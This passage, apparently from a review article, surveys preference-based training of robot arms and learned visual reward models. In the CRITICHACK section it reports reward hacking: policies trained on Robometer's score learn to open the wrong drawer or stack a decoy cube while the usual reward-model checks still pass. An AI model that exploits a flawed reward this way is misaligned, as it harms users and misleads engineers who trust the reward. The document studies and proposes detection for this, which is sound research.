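The synthetic rankings add no new opinions from the user. They only extend what the user expressed in 20 rankings, mistakes included, to more examples. If the learned reward orders nine out of ten pairs correctly, the table above suggests a large improvement. But if it relies on the wrong feature, 200 rankings will only reinforce that mistake in the policy.

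The 20 real rankings may also contain less information than their number suggests. If the ranked videos had the same mix as the base policy's cup tests (3 good runs out of 15) and the computer chose three at random each time, only about 48% of the rankings would include both a good and a bad run. In the rest, the user would be ranking three runs with the same fault or, rarely, three good ones. For the chips, with 6 good runs out of 15, about 72% would include both. So RAPL may have learned to recognise a clean lift of the cup from about ten useful comparisons.

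RAPL saves the user's time but not the robot's, because it can only score a motion from video after the arm has carried it out. With real chips, the arm must squeeze some bags during training before it learns to avoid squeezing them.

### What happened on the real arm?

After the extra training, Tian and colleagues tested each policy in 15 random set-ups, using the same procedure as for the base policy. The alignment score is the share of runs that the user graded as good.

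| Rankings used to train the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 from a person | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Synthetic, from RAPL with 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Synthetic, from an ordinary reward model with 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic, from an ordinary reward model with 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic, transport with a progress-trained network | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
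| Synthetic, transport with the R3M network | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Synthetic, transport with the hidden-parts network | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With RAPL, the arm learned to lift the cup by its handle, hold the bag by a corner and keep hold of the fork by its handle while placing it in the bowl. The average score over the three tasks rose from 0.27 to 0.67, the same as with 100 human rankings. This match is the basis for the claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much human feedback.

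The comparison is somewhat uneven because DPO received 200 rankings from RAPL but only 100 from the person. More human rankings might have produced a better policy. After training on the 100 human rankings, the robot still left the user unhappy with about a third of the runs. A faulty reward can't explain those runs, because this training used no learned reward. Either 100 rankings were too few, DPO didn't change the policy enough, or the arm made mistakes unrelated to the user's preferences.

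The ordinary reward model hardly helped when it had the same 20 rankings as RAPL. Tian and colleagues conclude that it failed to learn the difference between preferred and unwanted behaviour. The R3M network lowered the score on the chips task from 0.4 to 0.1. A drop would be expected if most of its synthetic rankings favoured the squeeze, but Tian and colleagues don't report how many were correct.

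The table omits an obvious alternative, which is to retrain the policy by plain imitation using only the recordings that show the preferred grip. This would have been possible if half of the cup and chips recordings already showed that grip, as in the companion experiment by Wu and colleagues. Sorting 100 recordings is more work than giving 20 rankings, and it requires access to the original data. But this method needs no reward, and a comparison would have shown how much the more elaborate method adds.

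### How much can 15 tests show?

RAPL's score of 0.8 for the cup means 12 good runs out of 15, so one run changes a score by almost 0.07. Tian and colleagues give no error bars for the real arm, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for RAPL's true success rate on the cup is about 55% to 93%.

The improvement with the cup is still hard to explain by luck. If training had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 12 good runs would occur in about 0.3% of experiments, according to Fisher's exact test, a common method for comparing small samples. The figure is between 14% and 27% for the chips and between 13% and 25% for the fork. These are ranges because the published scores are rounded, which leaves the exact counts uncertain. Neither result would be convincing alone. With all three tasks combined, the figure drops below 0.1%, so RAPL very probably did change the arm's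 behaviour for the better.

The evidence that RAPL beats the other methods is weaker. Tian and colleagues describe its scores as significantly higher than those of all the baselines, but several of the gaps are only one or two runs. That was RAPL's lead over the reward model with 60 rankings on the cup and the fork, over the progress-trained network on the chips, and over the human rankings in the two tasks where it beat them. The gap to the reward model with the same 20 rankings is more convincing, because RAPL led by at least three runs in every task and by seven or eight with the cup.

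Following the majority of sampled plans can also make a moderate change in the policy look dramatic. Suppose training raises the share of plans that use the edge grip from 40% to 60%. A robot that carried out one random plan would use the edge grip in 20 more runs out of every 100. An arm that draws 100 plans and follows the majority would go from using it about 2% of the time to about 97%. The user benefits because fewer chips get crushed. But the alignment score measures the policy and the majority rule together, so the policy may still produce many plans that squeeze even when the score is high.

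### What is hidden in a good or bad grade?

Tian and colleagues don't report task success separately from the alignment score. A policy that avoided touching anything it shouldn't but dropped the cup would presumably score badly, as would one that lifted the cup successfully but put a finger in the water. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the new policies reduced side effects but failed more lifts, or whether some of the improvement came from fewer failed lifts.

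The fork was the only task where RAPL did worse than the human rankings, with 7 or 8 good runs compared with 10 or 11. Because RAPL penalises short violations only weakly, it may have taught the arm to hold the handle without teaching it to release the fork gently. But the gap could also be due to chance.

It is also unclear whose preferences the arm learned. Tian and colleagues refer to "the end-user" throughout and don't say how many people ranked videos or graded runs. They write that they labelled the 100 comparison rankings themselves, so the user may have been one of the researchers. They don't mention hiding from the grader which policy was in control. This probably makes little difference when the arm has its gripper in a cup, since few people would disagree about what they saw. The grader's expectations could more easily affect a judgment about whether the arm set the fork down "gently".

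### Preferences in cloth folding

Moletta, Welle and Kragic ran a larger experiment with a similar aim. Two small robot arms folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each of the nine combinations, one style was the user's favourite, another was unwanted, and the base policy had learned the third from 100 demonstrations. The researchers then provided 60 demonstrations each of the favourite and unwanted styles.

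This is harder than choosing between grips the policy has already learned, because the base policy's training data didn't include the favourite style. People gave feedback by demonstrating what they wanted instead of ranking the robot's attempts, and no learned reward was used.

Moletta, Welle and Kragic compared DPO with three related methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a good or bad label for each example instead of pairs, and measures whether the policy has moved towards the good examples and away from the bad ones. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) compares every good example in a batch with every bad one, and gives more weight to pairs whose examples look alike. Their own method, RKO, combines KTO's single labels with RPO's extra weight on similar-looking examples. They also compared all four methods with plain imitation of the 60 favourite demonstrations.

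The robot earned points for every correct pick and place in the favourite style, up to a total of 1. Each policy had 10 runs per combination. The table shows averages over the three styles, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
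| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO did better than plain imitation in all nine combinations, though individual runs varied widely. With the first trouser style, for example, RKO averaged 0.91 (standard deviation 0.17) and imitation averaged 0.70 (standard deviation 0.38). No single combination is conclusive, but if the two methods were equally good, RKO would do better in all nine only about once in 512 experiments. In a separate analysis, Moletta and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success and estimated the probability that RKO is better at 87% for trousers and 70.1% for sleeves.

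Plain DPO, which Tian and colleagues used, did worse than imitation in four of the nine combinations and slightly worse on average. Moletta and colleagues write at one point that the preference methods consistently beat imitation across all tasks, but their own tables contradict this. With the chips, DPO only had to shift the balance between familiar grips, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it makes the missing comparison with plain imitation more important, and it suggests that some of the bad runs remaining after training on 100 human rankings could be due to DPO. KTO or RKO might do better with the same feedback, and they could learn from single good or bad grades like those the user gave in the tests.

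Moletta and colleagues also varied the number of favourite demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one trouser style and one sleeve style. With 20 trouser demonstrations, RKO performed worst, and the robot often got into situations it had never seen in training. With more demonstrations, RKO again overtook imitation.

A shirt folded in the wrong style is undamaged, so these experiments are about taste, not harm. They suggest that examples of unwanted behaviour help a robot change how it works, but they don't show whether it would stop breaking things.

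### Does preference training reduce collisions?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, measured a kind of harm directly. They started with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitation, and let it attempt each task five times. No person ranked the attempts. One model divided the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and placing it on a plate. Other image models marked important points in the scene, and a language model wrote a cost function for each stage, covering things like collisions and the length of the path. The cost score for an attempt was

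cost score = exp(−(cost of stage 1 + cost of stage 2 + …))

The ranking also included whether the attempt succeeded and the probability the model assigned to it. GRAPE then paired the best and worst attempts for training. It applies the DPO formula to the whole attempt, adding up the log terms for every step. This suits side effects that only become visible over time, because the user or the program has to judge only the complete attempt.

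In 300 real-world trials on 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time on average. A version of DPO that compared single steps reached 39.3%, and imitation alone reached 32.3%. In simulation, training on random pairs of a success and a failure gave an average success rate of 34.6%, compared with 43.1% for pairs chosen by the full score. Further rounds of attempts and training added little, with 44.8% after the second round and 44.9% after the third.

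By adjusting the cost functions, Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of GRAPE, aimed at task completion, safety and efficiency. Unlike the experiments with the chips, these report success and harm separately:

| Policy | Real collisions | Real success | Simulated collisions | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
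| GRAPE, safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |

The safety version had the fewest collisions both on the real robot and in simulation. The headline 37.44% reduction is the average of the relative reductions in those two settings (44% and 31%, respectively). The safety version's success rate was about four or five percentage points lower than that of the version aimed at task completion. In one test, an obstacle stood between a box and the pot it had to go into. The task-completion version delivered the box but hit the obstacle, while the safety version went around it.

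The efficiency version is close to a real example of the problem illustrated earlier with invented grip rates. On the real robot, training for shorter movements raised the success rate by 17 points, but collisions also became more common. The increase in collisions was small, the table has no error margins, and in simulation the same kind of training made collisions less common. Training for task completion reduced collisions in both settings, perhaps because a robot that bumps into things also fails more often.

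Unlike RAPL, GRAPE depends on someone naming the harm. For the chips, that would mean asking for a cost on squeezing the bag.

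## Can a reward computed from camera images miss a violation or encourage it?

RAPL needs new rankings for each task and GRAPE needs new cost functions, but a general visual reward model needs neither. An engineer gives it a video of the robot and an instruction such as "pick up the bag of chips", and it returns a number to use as the reward, with no further training for that task. However, this reward may not be any lower if the chips break.

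### What do these models score?

RoboReward and Robometer, two prominent examples from 2026, both began as vision-language models, which are networks trained on pictures and text. RoboReward rates a video from 1 to 5 for progress on the task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain in *Robometer* (2026) that RoboReward learned from labels that closed-source vision-language models generated using altered instructions.

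For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. Its training data contained more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including simulations and failed attempts.

The progress labels came from the clock. In a successful demonstration with T frames,

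progress label at frame t = t / T

so the label is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. A failed attempt usually has no such label. Training uses it in comparisons, where the successful attempt at the same task counts as better. In other comparisons, the worse video shows a different task or runs partly backwards.

With labels like these, a demonstration that squeezes the bag of chips ends with a progress of 1, just like one that holds the bag by its edge. Two recordings of the same task are paired only if their outcomes or progress differ, so training never compares a careful lift with a careless one.

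Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also infer progress from time, treating later frames as further along in the task. They trained one model to estimate progress, another to recognise a completed task and a third to tell which of two frames is closer to the goal.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, sorts the outputs of such models into four types: scores for single moments, changes from one moment to the next, rankings, and program code that computes a reward. All four express how far the task has advanced, and none separately scores how the robot performs it. The survey comes closest to this in its discussion of models that receive a whole demonstration as the goal, because a demonstration, like RAPL's preferred videos, also specifies the intended procedure.

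A progress score can fall when the robot makes some kinds of mistake. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a progress estimator for two tasks, turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Their data mark the frames in which the robot made a mistake, such as dropping an object, and the estimator learns that progress falls during those frames and rises again afterwards. If progress has been growing by 0.01 per frame and has reached 0.5, a mistake lasting 20 frames lowers it to 0.3.

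All of these recordings end in success, so progress still ends at 1. If a robot's reward at each step were the change in progress, its total would be the same with or without the drop, unless later rewards counted for less. The robot also had to recover from the marked mistakes to finish its task. A robot that crushes the chips can finish without recovering, because the bag is already in the air.

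### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

In the October preprint *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot trains on such a reward. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure.

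The robot started with a diffusion policy trained by imitation, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's probability of success at the last frame as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. They ran the training five times each with Robometer and the simulator's signal, and three times with each of the other rewards. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

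| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's own signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Robometer raised the robot's success rate and its rate of opening the wrong drawer by about the same amount. The simulator's signal mainly raised the success rate. The 9.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

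The published recipe combines Robometer's progress score with a penalty for every step, and ends an attempt once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer runs, this threshold would have stopped 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes.

A wrong-object failure is not a side effect in the sense of the crushed chips, because the robot has not done what it was asked to do. It resembles the fork that landed outside the bowl. The last column of the table comes closer, since it counts every run in which the upper drawer opened by more than 20 millimetres, including those where the robot also opened the middle one. Luo and colleagues separate these cases in a larger comparison, with eight rounds of training for each reward:

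| Outcome | Robometer | Simulator's own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Success, upper drawer left alone | +4.8 | +10.8 |
| Success, upper drawer opened too | +5.1 | +3.7 |
| Wrong-object failure | +10.2 | +1.9 |
| Other failure | −20.1 | −16.4 |

The second row shows the true side effect, in which the robot did its job but also disturbed something else. This became more common under both rewards, and the 1.4-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. The simulator's signal measures success perfectly accurately, but it covers only the middle drawer, so it did not prevent the increase. About half of the extra successes under Robometer also involved opening the upper drawer, compared with about a quarter under the simulator's signal.

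Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy and a cabinet built to match the simulation. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before the extra training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's signal. These success rates are low, and the 95% interval for the gap in wrong-object failures is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. But all three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the simulator's signal.

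### Why do the usual checks pass?

Robometer distinguished successes from failures, and the robot succeeded more often after training. These are the checks an engineer would normally run on a reward model.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over the starting policy's runs, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

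The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, in most of which the robot achieved little. Robometer's AUROC for successes against those others was 0.914, which gives

(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

A reward model can fail on the few difficult comparisons and still have high overall accuracy, because most comparisons are easy. For example, if a crushed bag looks the same as an intact one in the camera images, the model could still seem accurate because it recognises the runs where the bag never left the table.

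Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names. They kept the videos the same and changed the instruction to "open the top drawer". Runs that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, and runs that had opened the top drawer scored 0.60, even though only the top-drawer runs matched the new instruction. With the instruction "pick up the cup", every kind of run scored below 0.02. Robometer therefore distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward-8B also gave slightly higher scores to the wrong drawer in this test.

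The second check passed because training can make a good and a bad outcome more common at the same time. According to the earlier reweighting formula, the growth of an outcome under gentle training depends on

average reward for that outcome − average reward for all runs

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs. Successes and wrong-object failures thus scored 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall average, so the formula predicts that both will become more common, at similar rates relative to their starting shares. They will replace the other failures, which scored about 0.18. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without outscoring success, as long as it scores higher than the runs in which little happened.

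The full formula, adjusted to match the rise in reward during training, predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Luo and colleagues note that fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, which the formula leaves out.

When training optimizes the reward harder, the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler form of training that could only choose among 24 fixed sets of random numbers that the policy used to generate its movements. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would have noticed that, but the same flaw was harder to spot in the main experiment because success was still rising.

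### Predicting the fault before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's runs, so it can give a warning before any training. Luo and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube lay elsewhere as a decoy.

In this task, the decoy's score has to be compared with the score for stacking the right cube. Comparing it with all runs would be misleading because the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so if it took the decoy more often, it took the right cube less often. In general, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the runs it competes with.

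Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube in the second position, whichever cube was there and regardless of the instruction. When a decoy of nearly the same red was in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the right cube scored 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would make this mistake more common, and it rose from 20% to 69% of runs.

They predicted no increase in two other arrangements. One had the right cube in the second position. The other had the decoy there but trained the robot with blue as well as near-red decoys. Robometer scored the blue decoy so low that the right cube's position had the higher average score across both colours. In both arrangements, the mistake rate fell from 18% to zero, and the robot succeeded in more than 80% of runs.

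The resulting check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy, without training it further.
2. Label each run as a success, the fault of interest or another failure.
3. Score all the runs with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score for the fault with that of the runs it competes with. If the fault scores higher, training will probably make it more common.

The check took 120 to 512 runs, while one round of training took 5,040. It gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training in seven of them. It also works with real videos, which a person can label. On the real arm, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all of the starting policy's trials.

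One could run a similar check on the chips, although the fault occurs in successful lifts as well as failed ones. Suppose a reward model gives 0.65 to any successful lift and 0.15 to any failed one, regardless of grip. With the earlier invented success rates of 80% for the edge grip and 95% for the middle grip, the edge grip averages 0.55 and the middle grip about 0.63. If 60% of the runs use the middle grip, the average for all runs is about 0.6. The middle grip scores above that average, so the check would indicate that training will lead to more squeezing.

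The check predicts only whether a fault will become more common, so it would give no warning if the two grips were equally reliable, even if squeezing was already common. It also requires someone to think of the fault and label it, so the harm must still be named.

### Would putting the other objects back help?

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward. After each simulated run, the computer goes back to the eight moments used for scoring. At each one, it moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and redraws the picture. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new pictures show the upper drawer where it began and the middle drawer still closed, so there is little progress to reward.

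The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results with the simulator's own signal. The mistake disappeared in the cube arrangement where it had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. Redrawing the pictures without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

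Luo and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of giving no reward if any unnamed object has moved. With a limit of 1 millimetre, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 runs. The robot normally nudges the other drawers while opening the right one, and in 85 of the 88 original successes it had moved another drawer by more than the limit. The rule therefore withheld the reward for almost all the behaviour the robot was supposed to learn. A looser limit might work better, but someone would have to choose it for each task.

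The repaired reward doesn't penalize such nudges because it ignores them, and for the same reason it doesn't discourage side effects. The upper drawer looks the same in the picture whether the robot opens both drawers or leaves the upper one alone. The share of runs in which the upper drawer opened still rose by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 under the simulator's signal. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the computer would make the vase upright again in the picture before Robometer received it.

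This method would not help prevent crushed chips. The instruction names the bag, so the computer leaves the bag where the robot put it. If the computer moved the bag back to the table, it would also remove the reward for lifting it. A more detailed simulator could leave the bag in the air and restore the chips inside, but then a crushing lift would score the same as a gentle one.

Opening the upper drawer earns reward because it looks like the requested task, so removing that resemblance removes the incentive. Crushing the chips, by contrast, earns no reward itself, because the reward comes from the lift. Discouraging it requires lowering the reward when it happens. The cup and the fork pose the same problem as the chips, since the instruction names both and the harm depends on where the gripper touches them.

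Another of the researchers' remedies is more promising for the chips. They fitted a simple classifier to 384 drawer runs labelled by the simulator, then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's estimated probability of success. With a different starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures about the same, while Robometer alone had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. A classifier that recognised squeezes could lower the reward for lifting in the same way. It would need labelled examples of squeezes, and RAPL's 20 rankings provide similar information with less labelling.

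### Can the user put the preference in the instruction?

General reward models take instructions in words, so the user could ask the robot to pick up the bag "by the edge, without crushing the chips". This would work only if the added words changed the score in the right way. The drawer test gives some reason for doubt, because changing "middle" to "top" didn't make Robometer prefer the top drawer.

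Scores can also change when an instruction is reworded but the task stays the same. For *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (September 2026), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues collected 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of the robots' instructions. They asked vision-language models to score each video from 1 to 5 under every wording. One model gave opposite scores to the same video for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

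The table shows how often a video received a score of 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. The rewordings replaced words with synonyms, rearranged the sentence, or switched between describing an action and its result.

| Model | Synonyms | Sentence structure | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
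| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

The two RoboReward models were much more consistent than most of the general-purpose models, and their scores were closer to human judgments of progress. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to training on robot videos with reward labels, since larger general-purpose models weren't reliably more consistent. Even so, RoboReward-8B could switch between scoring a video as a failure and as a success, for about one video in ten, when the wording changed from describing an action to describing a result. When a model picked the best of several attempts, greater inconsistency was associated with worse choices.

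These tests don't show whether a request for care would have the intended effect. The researchers discarded any rewording that changed the meaning, even through a small modifier such as "slowly". A reward model that ignored "gently" could therefore do very well on this benchmark. A test for that would score careful and careless lifts with and without the extra word and check whether adding it lowered only the careless lifts' scores.

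### Force

Even a model that responded correctly to every word would depend on what the camera shows. A gripper's force is often difficult to see, particularly if the object doesn't visibly change shape.

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that involve contact, measures force directly. The researchers trained two policies that relied on a wrist camera: a Diffusion Policy, the same type as the one that crushed the chips, and π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They also trained a version of each that received signals from soft touch sensors on the fingertips. Each policy had 100 demonstrations and 30 test runs per task. The table shows the share of runs in which the force at the robot's wrist exceeded 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4-kilogram object.

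| Task | Diffusion Policy | With touch | π0.5 | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 33% | 27% | 27% | 83% |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 10% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Plug in a charger | 80% | 83% | 40% | 40% |
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 10% | 63% | 7% | 43% |
| Take one utensil from a bin | 97% | – | 47% | – |
| Pick up a thin card | 57% | – | 60% | – |

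In the charger task, the policies kept pushing when the pins had missed the holes. The researchers' measurements of real outlets suggest that plugging in a charger takes about 5 to 37 newtons, so a force above 40 newtons was more than needed.

The doorknob task is the clearest case where the result doesn't show how the robot achieved it. All four policies opened the door in at least 29 of 30 runs, but the share of forceful runs ranged from 7% to 63%. A reward based only on whether the door opened would score the four policies nearly the same. A reward computed from video could distinguish them better only if the extra force had a visible effect.

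These experiments tested policies, not reward models, and none of the objects was soft or easy to crush. The force measurement would also detect crushed chips poorly, because when two fingers press on a bag from opposite sides, the forces largely cancel before reaching the wrist. Detecting the squeeze requires a sensor in the fingers.

The touch sensors in the fingers did not meaningfully improve success, force or speed on the standard tasks. Xiang and colleagues give several reasons. The sensors covered only the inside of the fingertips, so they missed collisions with the back of a finger. The policies also failed to learn some things the human demonstrators did by feel, such as searching for the holes in the outlet. With the Allen key, the policies often stopped too early because they reacted to the key slipping in the gripper, which can happen before the screw is tight.

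Touch did help in one test, in which the researchers changed the door so that the knob had to turn 72 or 80 degrees instead of 60, though the door looked the same. The Diffusion Policy with touch still succeeded in 80% of runs at 72 degrees and about 53% at 80. The success rates of the other three policies fell by half at 72 degrees and almost to zero at 80.

When the doorknob was slightly smaller, every policy still closed the gripper to the width that had suited the original knob, and failed in all ten runs. A policy that did the same with a bag of chips would press harder on a fuller bag, though nobody has tested this. The bag would at least touch the sensors on the inner fingertips, so a reward could penalize pressing too hard if someone knew how much force the chips can take.

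### Contamination

A camera can record the gripper entering the cup of water, but not what the gripper leaves behind. It can also miss the dip itself, depending on when the pictures are taken. In the drawer experiments, Robometer received eight frames from each run of 300 steps, or about one every 43 steps. At that rate, a 40-step dip could fall entirely between two frames. More frequent pictures would prevent this.

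Camera images would not show whether the gripper was clean. A gripper that has just handled raw chicken may look the same as a freshly washed one, and a video of the current task doesn't show the previous one. Touch sensors wouldn't help either, because they measure pressure, not germs. The robot would need a record of what its gripper had touched since the last cleaning, or a sensor that can detect germs.

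RAPL learns where the user wants the gripper to be, so it doesn't need to detect what the gripper touched before. A gripper on the handle keeps the water clean either way. The gripper's visible position is a less reliable guide for the chips, because a robot could hold the bag by the edge and still squeeze hard enough to break them.

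## What if the right grasp depends on the situation?

A grasp that suits one request can be wrong for another. For each of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the robot a second instruction that reversed the preferred grasp.

| Task | First instruction | Right grasp | Changed instruction | Right grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Serve the water to a guest | Handle | The handle has oil on it | Rim |
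| Bag of chips | Minimise contact, to avoid crushing the contents | Edge | Maximise stability and don't drop the bag | Middle |
| Fork | Keep it sanitary for eating | Handle | Maximise the area of contact | Tines |

A fork's tines are wider than its handle, so holding them gives more contact. Wu and colleagues describe changing only the words of the instruction and don't mention putting real oil on the cup.

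A reward fitted to the first preference now penalises what the user wants. In the earlier two-frame example, the squeeze would still score far below the edge grip when the user mainly worries that the bag will fall. A policy retrained on such a reward has the same problem. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the user approved of 80% of the cup runs after retraining. If the arm held the handle in all of those, at most 20% of the runs could have been right for a cup with an oily handle.

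Collecting more rankings would not be enough. If half came from each situation, they would cancel out, and the earlier formula for direct preference optimisation would leave the policy unchanged. The policy also needs a way to tell the situations apart, but the base policy has no language input. A reward computed from images could learn an exception for visible oil, but only if the user had ranked videos of oily cups.

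### Choosing among plans at run time

Wu and colleagues leave the policy as it is and choose among the plans it proposes. Their system, FOREWARN, takes five steps before the arm moves:

1. The base policy draws 100 plans.
2. The computer sorts them into six groups of similar motions and averages each group into one candidate plan.
3. A world model, a network trained to predict the results of the robot's actions, predicts what each candidate would lead to.
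4. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same model receives the six sentences and the instruction, and picks the plan that fits best.

In symbols, the robot carries out

best plan = the candidate with the highest R(predicted outcome; instruction)

The model answers a multiple-choice question, so no one writes R down or calculates it as a number. In the learned rewards for the chips, the user's preference was built into the score. Here the instruction is an input, so a new instruction can change the ranking of the plans without retraining.

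FOREWARN chooses among groups, so unlike the majority rule, it can select a grip that was less common in the demonstrations if that grip has its own group. But if a group mixed edge grips with middle grips, its average could be a grip that nobody had demonstrated.

Retraining took only 20 rankings per task from the user, but the system needs other preparation too. For each task, Wu and colleagues recorded 250 rollouts, including failures, and added the 100 original demonstrations. They used 300 of these recordings for training and 50 for testing. The world model needs examples of bad plans as well as good ones to predict both, so collecting the data can itself involve crushing chips. The researchers also wrote the descriptions by hand.

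The world model compresses the camera images into short lists of numbers and predicts how these will change over the next 64 steps. Wu and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of the vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, so that the model takes every fourth predicted list as input instead of pictures. They then fine-tuned about 0.27% of its parameters on the handwritten descriptions.

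Other researchers have applied this kind of run-time choice to general-purpose robot policies. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses it with a vision-language-action model that writes out a plan in words before it moves. A second model picks the movements whose predicted outcome best matches the plan. This keeps the robot's actions consistent with its plan, but it would not help if the plan included squeezing the bag. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) also treats existing policies as fixed and trains a visual checker to choose among the actions they propose.

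*Verify2Act* (2026) reverses the roles by having a vision-language model propose a few plans and a world model with a learned critic check them. The paper's reason is that vision-language models are good at planning in words but lack a grounded model of how actions change a scene. FOREWARN addresses the same weakness by predicting the outcome before the language model judges it.

### Did the robot follow the changed instructions?

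A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the preferred way. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, changed | Bag, changed | Fork, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Trained success classifier | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
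| Language model trained to pick plans directly | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Language model without a world model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The classifier is the closest thing in this experiment to a reward fitted to one preference. It uses the same world model but receives no instruction, and it was trained on recordings labelled good or bad under the first instruction. While that instruction applied, it did exactly as well as FOREWARN, so verbal descriptions gave no advantage. When the preference changed, the classifier did worse than the base policy on every task because it kept choosing grasps that suited the first instruction.

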